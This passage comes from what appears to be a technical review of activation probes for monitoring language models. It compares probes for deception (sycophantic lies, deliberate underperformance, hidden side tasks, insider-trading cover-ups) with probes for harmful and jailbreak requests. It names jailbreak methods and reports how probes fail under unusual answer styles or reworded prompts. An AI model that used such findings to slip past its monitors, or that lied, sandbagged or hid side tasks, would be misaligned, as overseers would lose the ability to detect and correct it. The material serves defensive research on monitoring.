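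So the advantage isn't all luck, but the second check assumes that the operator has labelled examples of the kind of lies the monitor has to detect. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored nearly perfectly, so with enough labelled examples, training a new probe works better than choosing an old one. Choosing among ready-made probes is most useful when labels are scarce, because ranking sixteen probes takes less data than fitting the several thousand weights of a new one.

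The sixteen probes also overlap. The scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so these six are nearly the same probe. Bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure formed a looser group. Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence formed another, and the probe for invented sources was on its own. People might not group deception this way, since it puts a white lie told to spare someone's feelings in the same group as forged evidence.

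Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialised probes but didn't test a combination. They also trained each probe on only one pair of instructions, so their results don't show how a probe trained on all sixteen pairs would compare with the specialised probes.

### One linear probe for every known kind

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on many kinds of data at once. Their datasets contained true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. They added two kinds of lie that depend on what the user believes or wants.

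In the sycophantic lies, Llama-3.3-70B first answers a science question without pressure. A user who claims to be an expert then asks the same question and proposes a different answer, and the model switches to it. In the honest examples, the user proposes the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lies from the honest answers by detecting agreement.

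In the "expectation-inverted" set, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user expects false statements, Ying and colleagues label the true ones as lies. This label is open to dispute, because a model that tells the truth after being told to lie is disobeying but isn't asserting something it represents as false.

Logistic probes trained on any of the five ordinary types of lie worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, as expected if it had learned to flag true statements. But a single linear probe trained on all the types did well on every type, about matching the best individual probe for each.

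The success on expectation-inverted lies shows that the activations contain more than whether a statement is false and whether the user has asked for dishonesty. Suppose they contained only these two features, each as a coordinate that is 1 when the feature is present. A linear probe would need a positive weight on the falsehood coordinate to rank ordinary lies above honest statements, but a negative weight on it to rank expectation-inverted "lies" above their honest counterparts. No linear probe could do both. The additional information may be a feature for whether the statement defies the user's expectation. A probe that relied on this feature would be detecting disobedience as much as dishonesty.

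As in Jayabahu's game, poor transfer doesn't show that a single direction is inadequate. Ying and colleagues describe a spectrum of directions, some of which work for every kind of truth, others for only some kinds, and others for just one.

However, one direction can easily fit many kinds of lies at once in a space with many dimensions. Ying and colleagues used ten datasets, including three existing benchmarks. To do well on all of them, a direction has to rank the average lie above the average honest statement in each dataset. In a space with more than ten dimensions, some direction will do that for almost any ten pairs of averages, even if someone reverses the labels in half of the datasets. The spread around each average makes the task harder, but high scores on all ten still don't prove that the lies have anything in common. Reversing the labels in a few datasets and retraining would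 be a useful control. If the joint probe did just as well, its success would be weak evidence for a general feature of truth.

### Why perpendicular directions can agree

Many of these probes seemed unrelated when compared by cosine similarity, the usual measure of angle, which is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 for most pairs of datasets, even for definitions and facts about the world, where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99.

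Ying and colleagues replaced it with a covariance-weighted version:

similarity = wAᵀΣwB / √(wAᵀΣwA × wBᵀΣwB).

Here wA and wB are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their ordinary cosine is 0.1. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the other two have a variance of 1, the weighted similarity is 100/109, or about 0.92. The weights differ only on the coordinates that hardly vary, so the probes give most statements similar scores.

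This measure predicted probe transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line prediction accounts for.) Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the data's low effective dimensionality. The activations have 8,192 coordinates, but their effective dimensionality is below 100 according to the main text and below 200 according to the appendix. The ordinary cosine gives the thousands of nearly constant directions as much weight as the ones along which the activations vary.

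The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The一top of the fraction is the covariance of the scores, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations. Natarajan and colleagues used the same quantity to group their probes. If a probe trained on the test domain separates lies from honest statements almost perfectly, any probe whose scores agree with it must do well too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so researchers can use it to explain why an old probe failed on a new kind of lie, but they can't use it to predict the failure until someone has labelled examples.

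### Separating general from specific directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection, which Boxo and colleagues also used. The method trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, and then trains another probe. For a direction v of length 1, removal replaces each activation x with x − (v·x)v, which has no component along v. Ying and colleagues began by training probes on all the domains, and five rounds gave them five general directions. The first direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on insider trading.

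They next removed directions shared by only some of the domains, then trained a probe on each domain using what remained. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on nearly all the others. In a separate analysis, they erased the information that predicts truth in one domain and retrained probes on the rest. Directions shared by three to six domains explained the resulting losses in performance better than one universal direction or a separate direction for each domain.

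This leaves something for specialised probes to use, but it may not be truth, since a direction that works for only one dataset could reflect a peculiarity in how its false statements are worded. Ying and colleagues give some evidence against that explanation from steering Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions, most of the specific directions shifted the model towards correct answers, while the general direction shifted it towards incorrect ones. The effects were small, and a direction that is useful for steering may not be useful for detection.

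The number of probes a model needs may also depend on its training. Probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. After updating a model, an operator may therefore need separate probes for two kinds of lie that one probe used to detect.

### Does joint training reach kinds it has not seen?

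Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on sycophantic lying after training it on other examples of the same kind. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a harder test, in which the probe was trained on every task except the one it was tested on. Performance dropped substantially on every task. This test measures detection directly, so its result doesn't depend on low cosine similarity, which can be misleading. Even a joint probe trained on every task did slightly worse than probes trained for each one.

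Moustafa and colleagues also found a case where varied training data didn't help. They trained logistic probes on one kind of deception (invented facts, omissions or exaggerations) or on a mixture of all three, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench. The mixture was never the best training set. No single kind was best everywhere, and the best kind could change with the layer. On Convincing Game, for instance, exaggerations gave the best probe at the earlier layer and invented facts at the later one.

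Mixing may have failed here, though it worked for Ying and colleagues, because the training sample had only 1,000 examples and no test set consisted only of the same three kinds. Adding unrelated kinds to a small sample can blur a useful direction without adding the one the test requires.

Much larger samples have done better. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data and trained probes to detect statements that contradict something established earlier in the text. They tested the probes on agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the user's work. They also trained probes on smaller samples drawn equally from each family, and performance was still improving as the samples grew to the full training set.

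The simplest of the four designs compared trains a linear probe at each of several layers and averages the results. On most of the larger models, its AUROC was within 0.05 of the more complex designs. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, it scored 0.89, while small neural networks given the same activations scored 0.94, so a curved boundary seems to have helped. Two designs that combine information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98.

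Training on varied data can also make a probe less sensitive to style. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, which Jayabahu cites, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and found AUROCs of at least 0.998 on plain text. When the models answered in eight unusual styles, such as those of a pirate, a poet and an academic, the mean AUROC on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485, which is no better than guessing. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to 0.983. This shows that joint training can help probes handle new wording, but not that it helps with new kinds of deception, because the kind of lie may be the same in every style.

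### Choosing which directions to trust

A probe could also fail on new lies because it relies on the wrong parts of the activation. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing lies from Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. In the first, the model lies about its insider trading when it writes a report. In the second, it lies again when asked to confirm that it used no inside information. In the third, it deliberately does badly on a test.

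They described each activation by its first 100 principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the role-playing data vary along them. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved detection on the new dataset. They selected 8 to 15 components on average. The probe still learned its weights from the role-playing data alone.

| Test set | All activations | Selected components | Probe trained on the test set |
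|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the third set, the confirmations. The selected components recover most of the lost performance on the other two sets, but Yoo and Skapars needed labels from the new dataset to select them. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a probe trained on role-playing could achieve.

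Selecting a few components amounts to giving them an attention weight of 1 in an exemplar model and the rest a weight of 0. This could help an exemplar detector even more than a linear probe. In the earlier example with random variation in 4,000 directions, the nearest stored copy was right only 67% of the time. With 14 directions that included the informative one, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

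It is hard to know which components to attend to. People in category-learning experiments can use feedback to work this out, but the labels on role-playing lies were a poor guide to which components mattered in the other datasets. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily, the probe transferred about as badly as before.

Choosing components with a language model worked better. The model read the examples at both ends of each component, described the contrast and guessed whether it would apply elsewhere. One component it rated highly contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. The 19 components it preferred, chosen without any labels from the new datasets, closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

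The components that worked best also differed between datasets. A search on each full dataset chose 13 components for the insider-trading reports and 7 for the confirmations, with none in common, although both datasets concern the same misconduct. Each kind of lie may need its own directions, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for separate probes, because a greedy search on a few hundred examples can also choose different components that work equally well.

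### A direction, a subspace or a cone

Kumar tested whether deception in activation space is a single direction, a subspace, or a cone. If it is a single direction, a probe trained on one kind of deception should work on the others. In a subspace, several directions carry the information. A cone is narrower than a subspace because it includes only combinations of its directions with no negative weights. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) had reported that a low-dimensional cone can control whether a model treats statements as true.

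Kumar rejects the single direction, partly because one component gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five gave every model an AUROC above 0.90. But this result doesn't rule out a linear probe with one direction. The single component is the one along which the data vary most, and deception may not be the largest source of variation. A linear classifier that uses five components still combines them into one direction. The ordinary linear probes also used one direction each, and they scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

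The failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against a single shared direction. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer explained this failure, but retraining the probes at the best layer for the new kind didn't close the gap. No kind formed a statistically significant subspace of its own, so the signal seems to be spread over many weak features. The abstract includes no conclusion about the cone.

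The number of probes needed depends on whether lies occupy a cone or a full subspace. If a linear probe gives positive scores to two directions d1 and d2, it also gives a positive score to every positive combination of them, such as 2d1 + 3d2. One probe can therefore cover a whole cone if the cone is narrow enough and the lies aren't too close to its tip. A full subspace also contains −d1. If some lies were at d1 and others at −d1, with honest replies in between, no single threshold on a linear score could separate both groups of lies from the honest replies.

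### What separate prototypes can still add

One linear probe may detect all the known kinds of lie even when one prototype can't. In the running example, the nearest-mean probe missed the rare lies, but a different line caught both kinds. Ying and colleagues' joint probe used logistic regression, which can find such a line. Their result therefore supports training a probe on every kind of lie, but it doesn't support averaging the kinds into one prototype.

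Even where one linear probe is enough, separate probes can do better in noisy data. Suppose each kind of lie moves the activation 4 standard deviations in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and the kinds are equally common. A joint linear probe has to add up all the directions, so it includes the random variation from every direction, but each lie adds signal in only one. With k kinds, the separation shrinks from 4 to 4/√k standard deviations.

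An operator could instead keep one probe for each kind of lie and use the highest score. The table shows the share of lies that each method catches when it flags 1% of honest replies overall.

| Kinds of lie | Right probe known in advance | Highest score of all probes | One joint linear probe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 92% | 69% |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 37% |
| 16 | 95% | 78% | 9% |

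Real kinds of deception don't seem to be this independent. With ten kinds, the joint probe in this example would have an AUROC of only 0.81, compared with 0.998 for each specialist. Ying and colleagues' joint probe performed much closer to its specialists' level, so either the kinds share features or the separations are much larger than 4 standard deviations. If every lie also moved the activation 4 standard deviations in one shared direction, a probe using only that direction would catch 95% of lies, regardless of the number of kinds. It would also catch new kinds that had the shared feature.

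Separate probes can also work when no single line separates lies from honest replies, as in the earlier example where three kinds of lie surrounded the honest replies. There, three nearest-mean probes, each comparing honest replies with one kind of lie, catch all three kinds without flagging the honest replies. Taking the highest of their scores gives a boundary with several straight sides, which can surround the honest replies. A mixture model can also surround them, with a curved boundary.

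Having several probes also lets an operator add one for a newly discovered kind of lie without changing the others, and use whichever probe sets off an alarm as a clue to the kind of lie to look for. The overlapping scores that Natarajan and colleagues found make this clue less reliable, because a white lie and a forgery may set off the same probes.

### Routers, maxima and false alarms

Each probe added to a maximum can add false alarms. If each of sixteen probes flags 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%. If all the probes flagged the same replies, the rate would stay at 1%, but the extra probes would catch nothing new. To bring the combined rate back to 1% with independent errors, each probe must flag only about 0.06% of honest replies. These stricter thresholds are why the middle column of the table falls from 95% to 78%.

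Before taking a maximum, the operator also has to put the scores on a common scale. If one probe's scores on honest replies range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, nearly all of the highest scores will come from the first. The operator can correct this by subtracting each probe's average on ordinary traffic and dividing by its standard deviation. Rescaling doesn't stop probes from flagging innocent replies that resemble deception. A probe for white lies may flag politeness, and a probe for bluffing may flag a confident guess. Taking the maximum flags both, even though neither may matter to the operator.

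A router sends each reply to only one probe, so the probes' false alarms don't add up. Moustafa and colleagues propose this as future work, with a gate that might separate choices about safety from role-play. If each probe flags 1% of the honest replies sent to it, the overall false alarm rate is also 1%. But if the router sends a lie to the wrong probe, that probe will probably miss it. In the example with sixteen kinds, the router has to choose the right probe for about 82% of lies to do better than the maximum.

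The router also has to choose a probe before anyone knows whether the reply is a lie. It can look for signs of the situation, such as a dangerous question, a fictional scene or a user who claims to be an expert, but not for the kind of lie. This could work well when the same feature indicates lying in one situation and honesty in another, as in the expectation-inverted dataset. It would work badly when a model had its own reason to lie in an ordinary-looking conversation. Someone trying to avoid detection could also disguise one situation as another.

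Hollinsworth and colleagues faced a similar choice without using a router. Their probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about its conduct. In long agent transcripts, asking whether the model had done anything the user hadn't requested produced false positives, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. The narrower question reduced the false positives, but they had to know what they were looking for.

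An operator can use the highest score from several probes and have a language model check the alarms, much as Kramár and colleagues do when a probe's score is uncertain. Most false alarms would then never reach a person. But if sixteen independent probes each flagged 1% of honest replies, the language model would have to check about one honest reply in seven, which would use up much of the compute that probes save.

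## Is harm one direction or many?

If the training data are varied, one direction per layer is enough to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones, though the harmful requests may still form several clusters. Probes trained on narrower data can learn how harmful requests are usually phrased instead of what makes them harmful.

### A harm detector built from averages

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, which comes close to a pure prototype detector. It uses the activation of a prompt's last token at each layer of a language model. For each layer, it stores the average activation of harmful prompts, the average of harmless ones, and one covariance matrix shared by both classes. It calculates a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to each average and converts the two distances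 into a probability of harm. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities across layers. Many of the weights become zero during training, so the detector relies on only some of the layers, mainly those in the middle of Mistral and those near the end of OLMo2.

Each layer's classifier is linear because the two classes share a covariance matrix, so its two prototypes are equivalent to one direction and one threshold. The combination of layers isn't linear, because the detector turns each layer's score into a probability before weighting and adding it. A layer can't contribute more than its weight, however extreme its score.

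Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the detector on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and most of its alarms are correct. The detector uses only two averages per layer, and its F1 averaged 88.3 on Llama and 90.2 on OLMo2. It did about as well as WildGuard, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text, which scored 88.9. Four other guard models scored between 73.1 and 85.6.

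The scores behind these averages vary widely by benchmark. On Llama, the detector scored 99.6 on HarmBench but only 72.9 on OpenAI's moderation data and 69.2 on ToxicChat. WildGuard scored about the same on the last two, with 72.3 and 70.1, so the low scores are poor evidence against prototypes. Those two benchmarks may define harm differently from the training data, in which case no detector trained on WildGuardMix would do well on them.

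### How much the distance measure matters

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested the detector with ordinary (Euclidean) distance, and with the last layer alone. The table gives the average F1.

| Distance | Layers | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Euclidean | Last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean | Several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | Last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
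| Mahalanobis | Several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

At the last layer, switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance raises F1 by 6 to 10 points, while the averages used as prototypes stay the same. Adding more layers to the Mahalanobis version raises F1 by only 1 to 3 points. As in Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness, a poor result with ordinary distance doesn't mean the category has no usable prototype.

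Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, found a much smaller effect from correcting for covariance. They use linear discriminant analysis to find one harm direction per layer, scale each activation to length 1, and score how far it points in that layer's direction. A small neural network then classifies the prompt from seven features of these scores, such as the last score and the first layer at which the score is high. On Llama, the average F1 was 86.3 with the covariance correction and 85.8 with the plain difference of averages.

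Differences between the two methods could explain the disagreement. Scaling the activations removes some irrelevant variation before distances are computed. The neural network, unlike a nearest-mean rule, can also correct a badly placed threshold. F1 depends on the threshold, so part of the gap that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found may come from the boundary's position rather than its direction. Comparing the AUROCs would separate these two explanations.

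Mohammad and Bayazıt also tried random directions, which scored an F1 of 77.2 on Llama. An F1 in the high eighties is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the same procedure scores only about ten points lower without a harm direction.

### Harm that appears late

In Mohammad and Bayazıt's results, the scores of harmful prompts tend to rise from layer to layer, while those of harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate. The pattern varies by type of harm. On Llama, which has 32 layers, the score for violence becomes high at layer 9 on average and rises in 81% of the steps from one layer to the next. The score for social stereotypes becomes high only at layer 19 and rises in 58% of the steps, not much more than the 49% for harmless prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that one direction is not enough for harms that are diffuse and depend on culture. The figures support this only indirectly,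 because they measure how scores change across layers, not how many stereotyping prompts the detector misses.

Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, show the earliest rise, at about layer 7. Direct harmful requests don't reach the same point until layer 14. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the steady rise for jailbreaks to the model gradually inferring a concealed intention, but they also say that early layers mostly process the surface form of text. If so, a high score at layer 7 might mean that the direction detects the unusual style of jailbreaks before the model has identified the request.

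The harm directions were also stable. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained them on five random selections of 80% of the data, the cosine similarity between directions was above 0.97. Some of this similarity is expected, because any two selections share most of their examples. A direction can also be stable without representing a single kind of thing, just as the average of a thousand robins and a thousand penguins would hardly change between samples.

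### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts of one kind from ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the 55 probes' combined squared length. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that harm occupies very few dimensions.

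Another possible explanation is that all the probes are built with the same safe prompts. Suppose each probe's direction is the average for its kind of harm minus the average for the safe prompts. The direction is then c + eₖ, where c is the average of all the harmful prompts minus the safe average, and eₖ is how kind k differs from harm in general. Shah and colleagues didn't subtract the shared part, c, before they counted dimensions. If c is at least 4.4 times as long as a typical eₖ, it alone accounts for at least 95% of the squared length, however many directions the eₖ take up.

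The vector c includes everything that separates the harmful questions from those ten Alpaca prompts, so it reflects differences in length, topic and phrasing as well as harm. Comparing 55 bird species with the same ten fish would also give nearly one direction, and that direction would include the difference between air and water.

Chance peculiarities of the ten safe prompts can't explain the whole result. If the harmful and safe prompts came from the same pool, only chance would separate their averages, and sharing the safe prompts would give any two probes a cosine similarity of about 0.5. One direction would then account for about 51% of the probes' squared length. Reaching 95% requires a systematic difference between the harmful and safe prompts, but that difference needn't be harm. Researchers could check by training 55 probes for harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against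 the same ten prompts. If those probes also shared one direction, the result for harm would mean little. Shah and colleagues didn't run this control.

Other results suggest that the probes learned little about particular harms. When an algorithm grouped the 55 probes by their weights, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. Shah and colleagues also listed the ten highest-scoring words for some of the probes. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". With only ten harmful prompts per probe, the differences between probes may be mostly noise.

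Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, which resembles what Boxo and colleagues found for deception. Many directions therefore separate these particular examples, but this doesn't mean that different directions represent different harms, because the new probes were also much alike, with one direction accounting for at least 84% of their squared length.

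Even these accuracies are hard to interpret because of the test sets. Each probe had twenty prompts, so a 10% test set would contain two of them. If Shah and colleagues split the data by token, the probe would have been tested on words from prompts used to train it. They also tested the 55 probes together on new data from HarmBench and school mathematics problems, taking the highest score from any probe. Mean accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

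In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network on Llama's activations and reached F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three datasets. They conclude that the safety information is linearly separable, but a six-layer network can also learn nonlinear boundaries. They didn't report a linear probe for comparison, so their results don't show whether one direction would have been enough.

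### Probes that learn the phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm probes detect harm. They trained probes to separate harmful questions from Alpaca's instructions, using the last token's activation at the last layer. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. On HarmBench, they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the training set.

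GPT-4o then rewrote harmful requests to remove the harm while keeping the wording nearly the same, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share flagged fell to 17% or less. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, which suggests that classifying those datasets doesn't require any understanding of harm.

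The probe's design doesn't seem to cause these failures. Wang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small neural network, and all three misclassified at least 70% of the rewritten requests. They also tried probing the first, middle and last layers, and accuracy on new harmful requests was poor at each.

The training data are a more likely cause. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used the last token, and their last-layer version is also linear, but they trained on WildGuardMix. With several layers, their detector had an F1 score of 99.6 on HarmBench using Llama, and 97.4 on XSTest, the benchmark from which Wang and colleagues took the questions with alarming words. An F1 of 97.4 means about five errors of any kind for every hundred harmful prompts caught, so the detector must have flagged harmless questions at a far lower rate than Wang and colleagues found.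 A linear probe can therefore learn to pass many harmless questions that look harmful. The two studies also differ in other ways, so it would be useful to train both detectors on both datasets.

Wang and colleagues also prompted the models to classify requests as harmful or not, and the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on each of four datasets. The models can evidently detect harm that the probes miss. But those datasets didn't include the rewritten requests, so the comparison doesn't show that the models would have avoided the probes' false alarms.

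### What companies have deployed

Google and Anthropic have each tested probes for a narrow kind of harm under conditions close to real use. Research by Kramár and colleagues, which informed Google's deployed cyberattack probes, shows that it is easy to mistake a pooling problem for a problem with the direction.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Innocent security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
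|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

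The weighted error covers all nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues trained the first two probes the same way, and only the pooling and threshold differ. The moving average detects nearly all the long attacks that the mean misses. The direction was therefore good enough to detect the attacks, but it also responded to a lot of innocent material about security.

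The attention probe with sliding windows did much better overall. It passes the activations through a small neural network, then combines the scores of ten heads, each with its own direction. Harm may need several directions, but the neural network and the pooling could also explain the improvement. Going from ten heads to twenty raised the error slightly, from 2.6% to 2.7%. In another design, which adds up the highest score from each head, using twenty heads raised the error from 5.4% to 38.1%, mainly because the probe flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. As with several deception probes, each additional maximum adds another chance of a false alarm.

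No detector was best on every test, and the sliding-window probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts handled them about as well as the new design did, but using long prompts made training take 22 times as much compute.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic linear probe that uses a single direction to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe is trained on the activations from all layers, joined into one vector, and using fewer layers made it worse. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

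Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe in a way that moves it away from a prototype. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with several innocent paragraphs, and an average over all its tokens would include those paragraphs in the prototype of harm. They instead smooth the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight in training to the places where the harm scores are highest. An innocent opening therefore has little effect on the probe's direction, but a high-scoring false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

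In December 2025 the full system ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scored the traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged passed the second check. A single direction was an excellent first filter here, but at that threshold it would have refused too much traffic to be used alone.

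The moderators tested on public benchmarks fall far short of this standard. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector flagged 5.3% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca when run on Llama. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a false alarm rate of about 1% on harmless prompts, still twenty times Anthropic's refusal rate. Neither company's results show that one probe could cover harm in general, because each company built a detector for one type of harm.

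### Is harm more like a prototype than deception is?

So far, prototypes seem to work better for harm than for deception. A harm probe that used two averages per layer and a suitable distance measure came close to the best guard model on a varied set of benchmarks. A deception probe that used a difference of averages and was trained on direct lies ranked Mistral's false denials of knowledge as less deceptive than its honest answers. The size of the gap means little, because the benchmarks and measures differ and the deception tests were chosen partly for their difficulty.

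Chat models may represent harm and deception differently because of how they are trained. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and answer others, which in effect labels requests as harmful or harmless. Such labels can make a model's representations of a category's members more similar, as they can in image classifiers. Developers can't label lies in the same way, because they usually don't know when a model is asserting something it represents as false.

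Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They tested their detector on versions of OLMo2 saved during training. Its mean F1 rose by 6 points between 40 billion and 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and by another 10 after fine-tuning. Models trained as assistants also lost less performance on unfamiliar datasets than models trained only on text. Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for assistants, but their probes had learned phrasing, which both types of model represent.

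If harmful requests form one category in the model because it was trained to refuse them, a harm probe may partly detect requests that the model has learned to refuse. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that their harm direction at a middle layer influences refusals. Such a probe could miss a request that violates an operator's policy but that the model would normally answer, such as one for a long passage from a recent novel. It might also flag harmless requests that the model refuses.

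Although a single direction has worked for harm, harmful requests may not cluster around a single centre. In the running example, both kinds of lie fell on the same side of a line but formed separate clumps. Harmful requests could be arranged the same way, with fraud, violence and hate in different regions on one side of a flat boundary. To find out, researchers would have to replace the one harmful average with several, keep the activations and the distance measure the same, and see whether the detector catches anything new.

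## What happens when a detector stores examples or uses clusters?

A detector that stores examples can recognise a repeated attack as soon as someone adds the first instance to its memory. We don't yet know whether it detects harm or deception better than a linear probe. A search of online preprints found no study that compares a linear probe with a labelled nearest-neighbour detector on the same activations.

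### A new prototype for every request

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, built a detector that stores activations from earlier jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For a new prompt, it takes the last token's activation at the layer where activations from the two kinds of prompt differ most. It then retrieves the most similar stored activations, averages those from jailbreaks and those from harmless prompts separately, and gives the new prompt the label of the closer average.

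Suppose a detector for the running example retrieves the k nearest lies and the k nearest honest replies by ordinary distance, then compares a new reply with the average of each group. This is a nearest-mean rule whose two prototypes change with every request. For a new rare lie at (−2, 4) and k = 2, the averages are (−2, 4) and (0, 0), so the detector catches the lie. With k = 10, it retrieves every example and becomes the ordinary nearest-mean probe, which misses the lie. The detector still catches the lie at k = 5 but misses it at k = 6, because common lies pull the lies' average too far away. So k plays much the same role as the sensitivity parameter c in the generalized context model.

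In the full system, a language model then drafts a response to the prompt, and another checks whether the first was right to answer or refuse. Their result can override the memory's and determines what the memory stores next. Leng and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4o mini in both of these roles. The table gives the share of attacks that each version caught.

| Attack | Memory alone | Agents alone | Both |
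|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG (adds an optimised string of characters) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN (evolves role-play prompts) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (one model refines prompts against another) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DrAttack (splits a request into innocent parts) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Base64 (encodes the request) | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
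| Mean | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that the agents and the memory are both indispensable, but the agents did as well on average without the memory. The memory helped most on PAIR and hurt most on Base64, where it caught nothing and the combined system caught fewer attacks than the agents alone. The full system did worst on Llama-2-7B, so the memory may be more useful on other models.

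These figures also don't measure false alarms. The F1 scores reported beside them match what a test containing only attacks would give, and a detector that flagged every prompt would score 1.00 on such a test. Leng and colleagues report few false alarms in separate tests on three datasets that include harmless prompts, but those results are for the whole system, not the memory alone.

Detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the system could store past examples, and stayed flat when it couldn't. Later attacks in such a series can closely resemble earlier ones, which gives stored examples an advantage.

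### A memory of concepts

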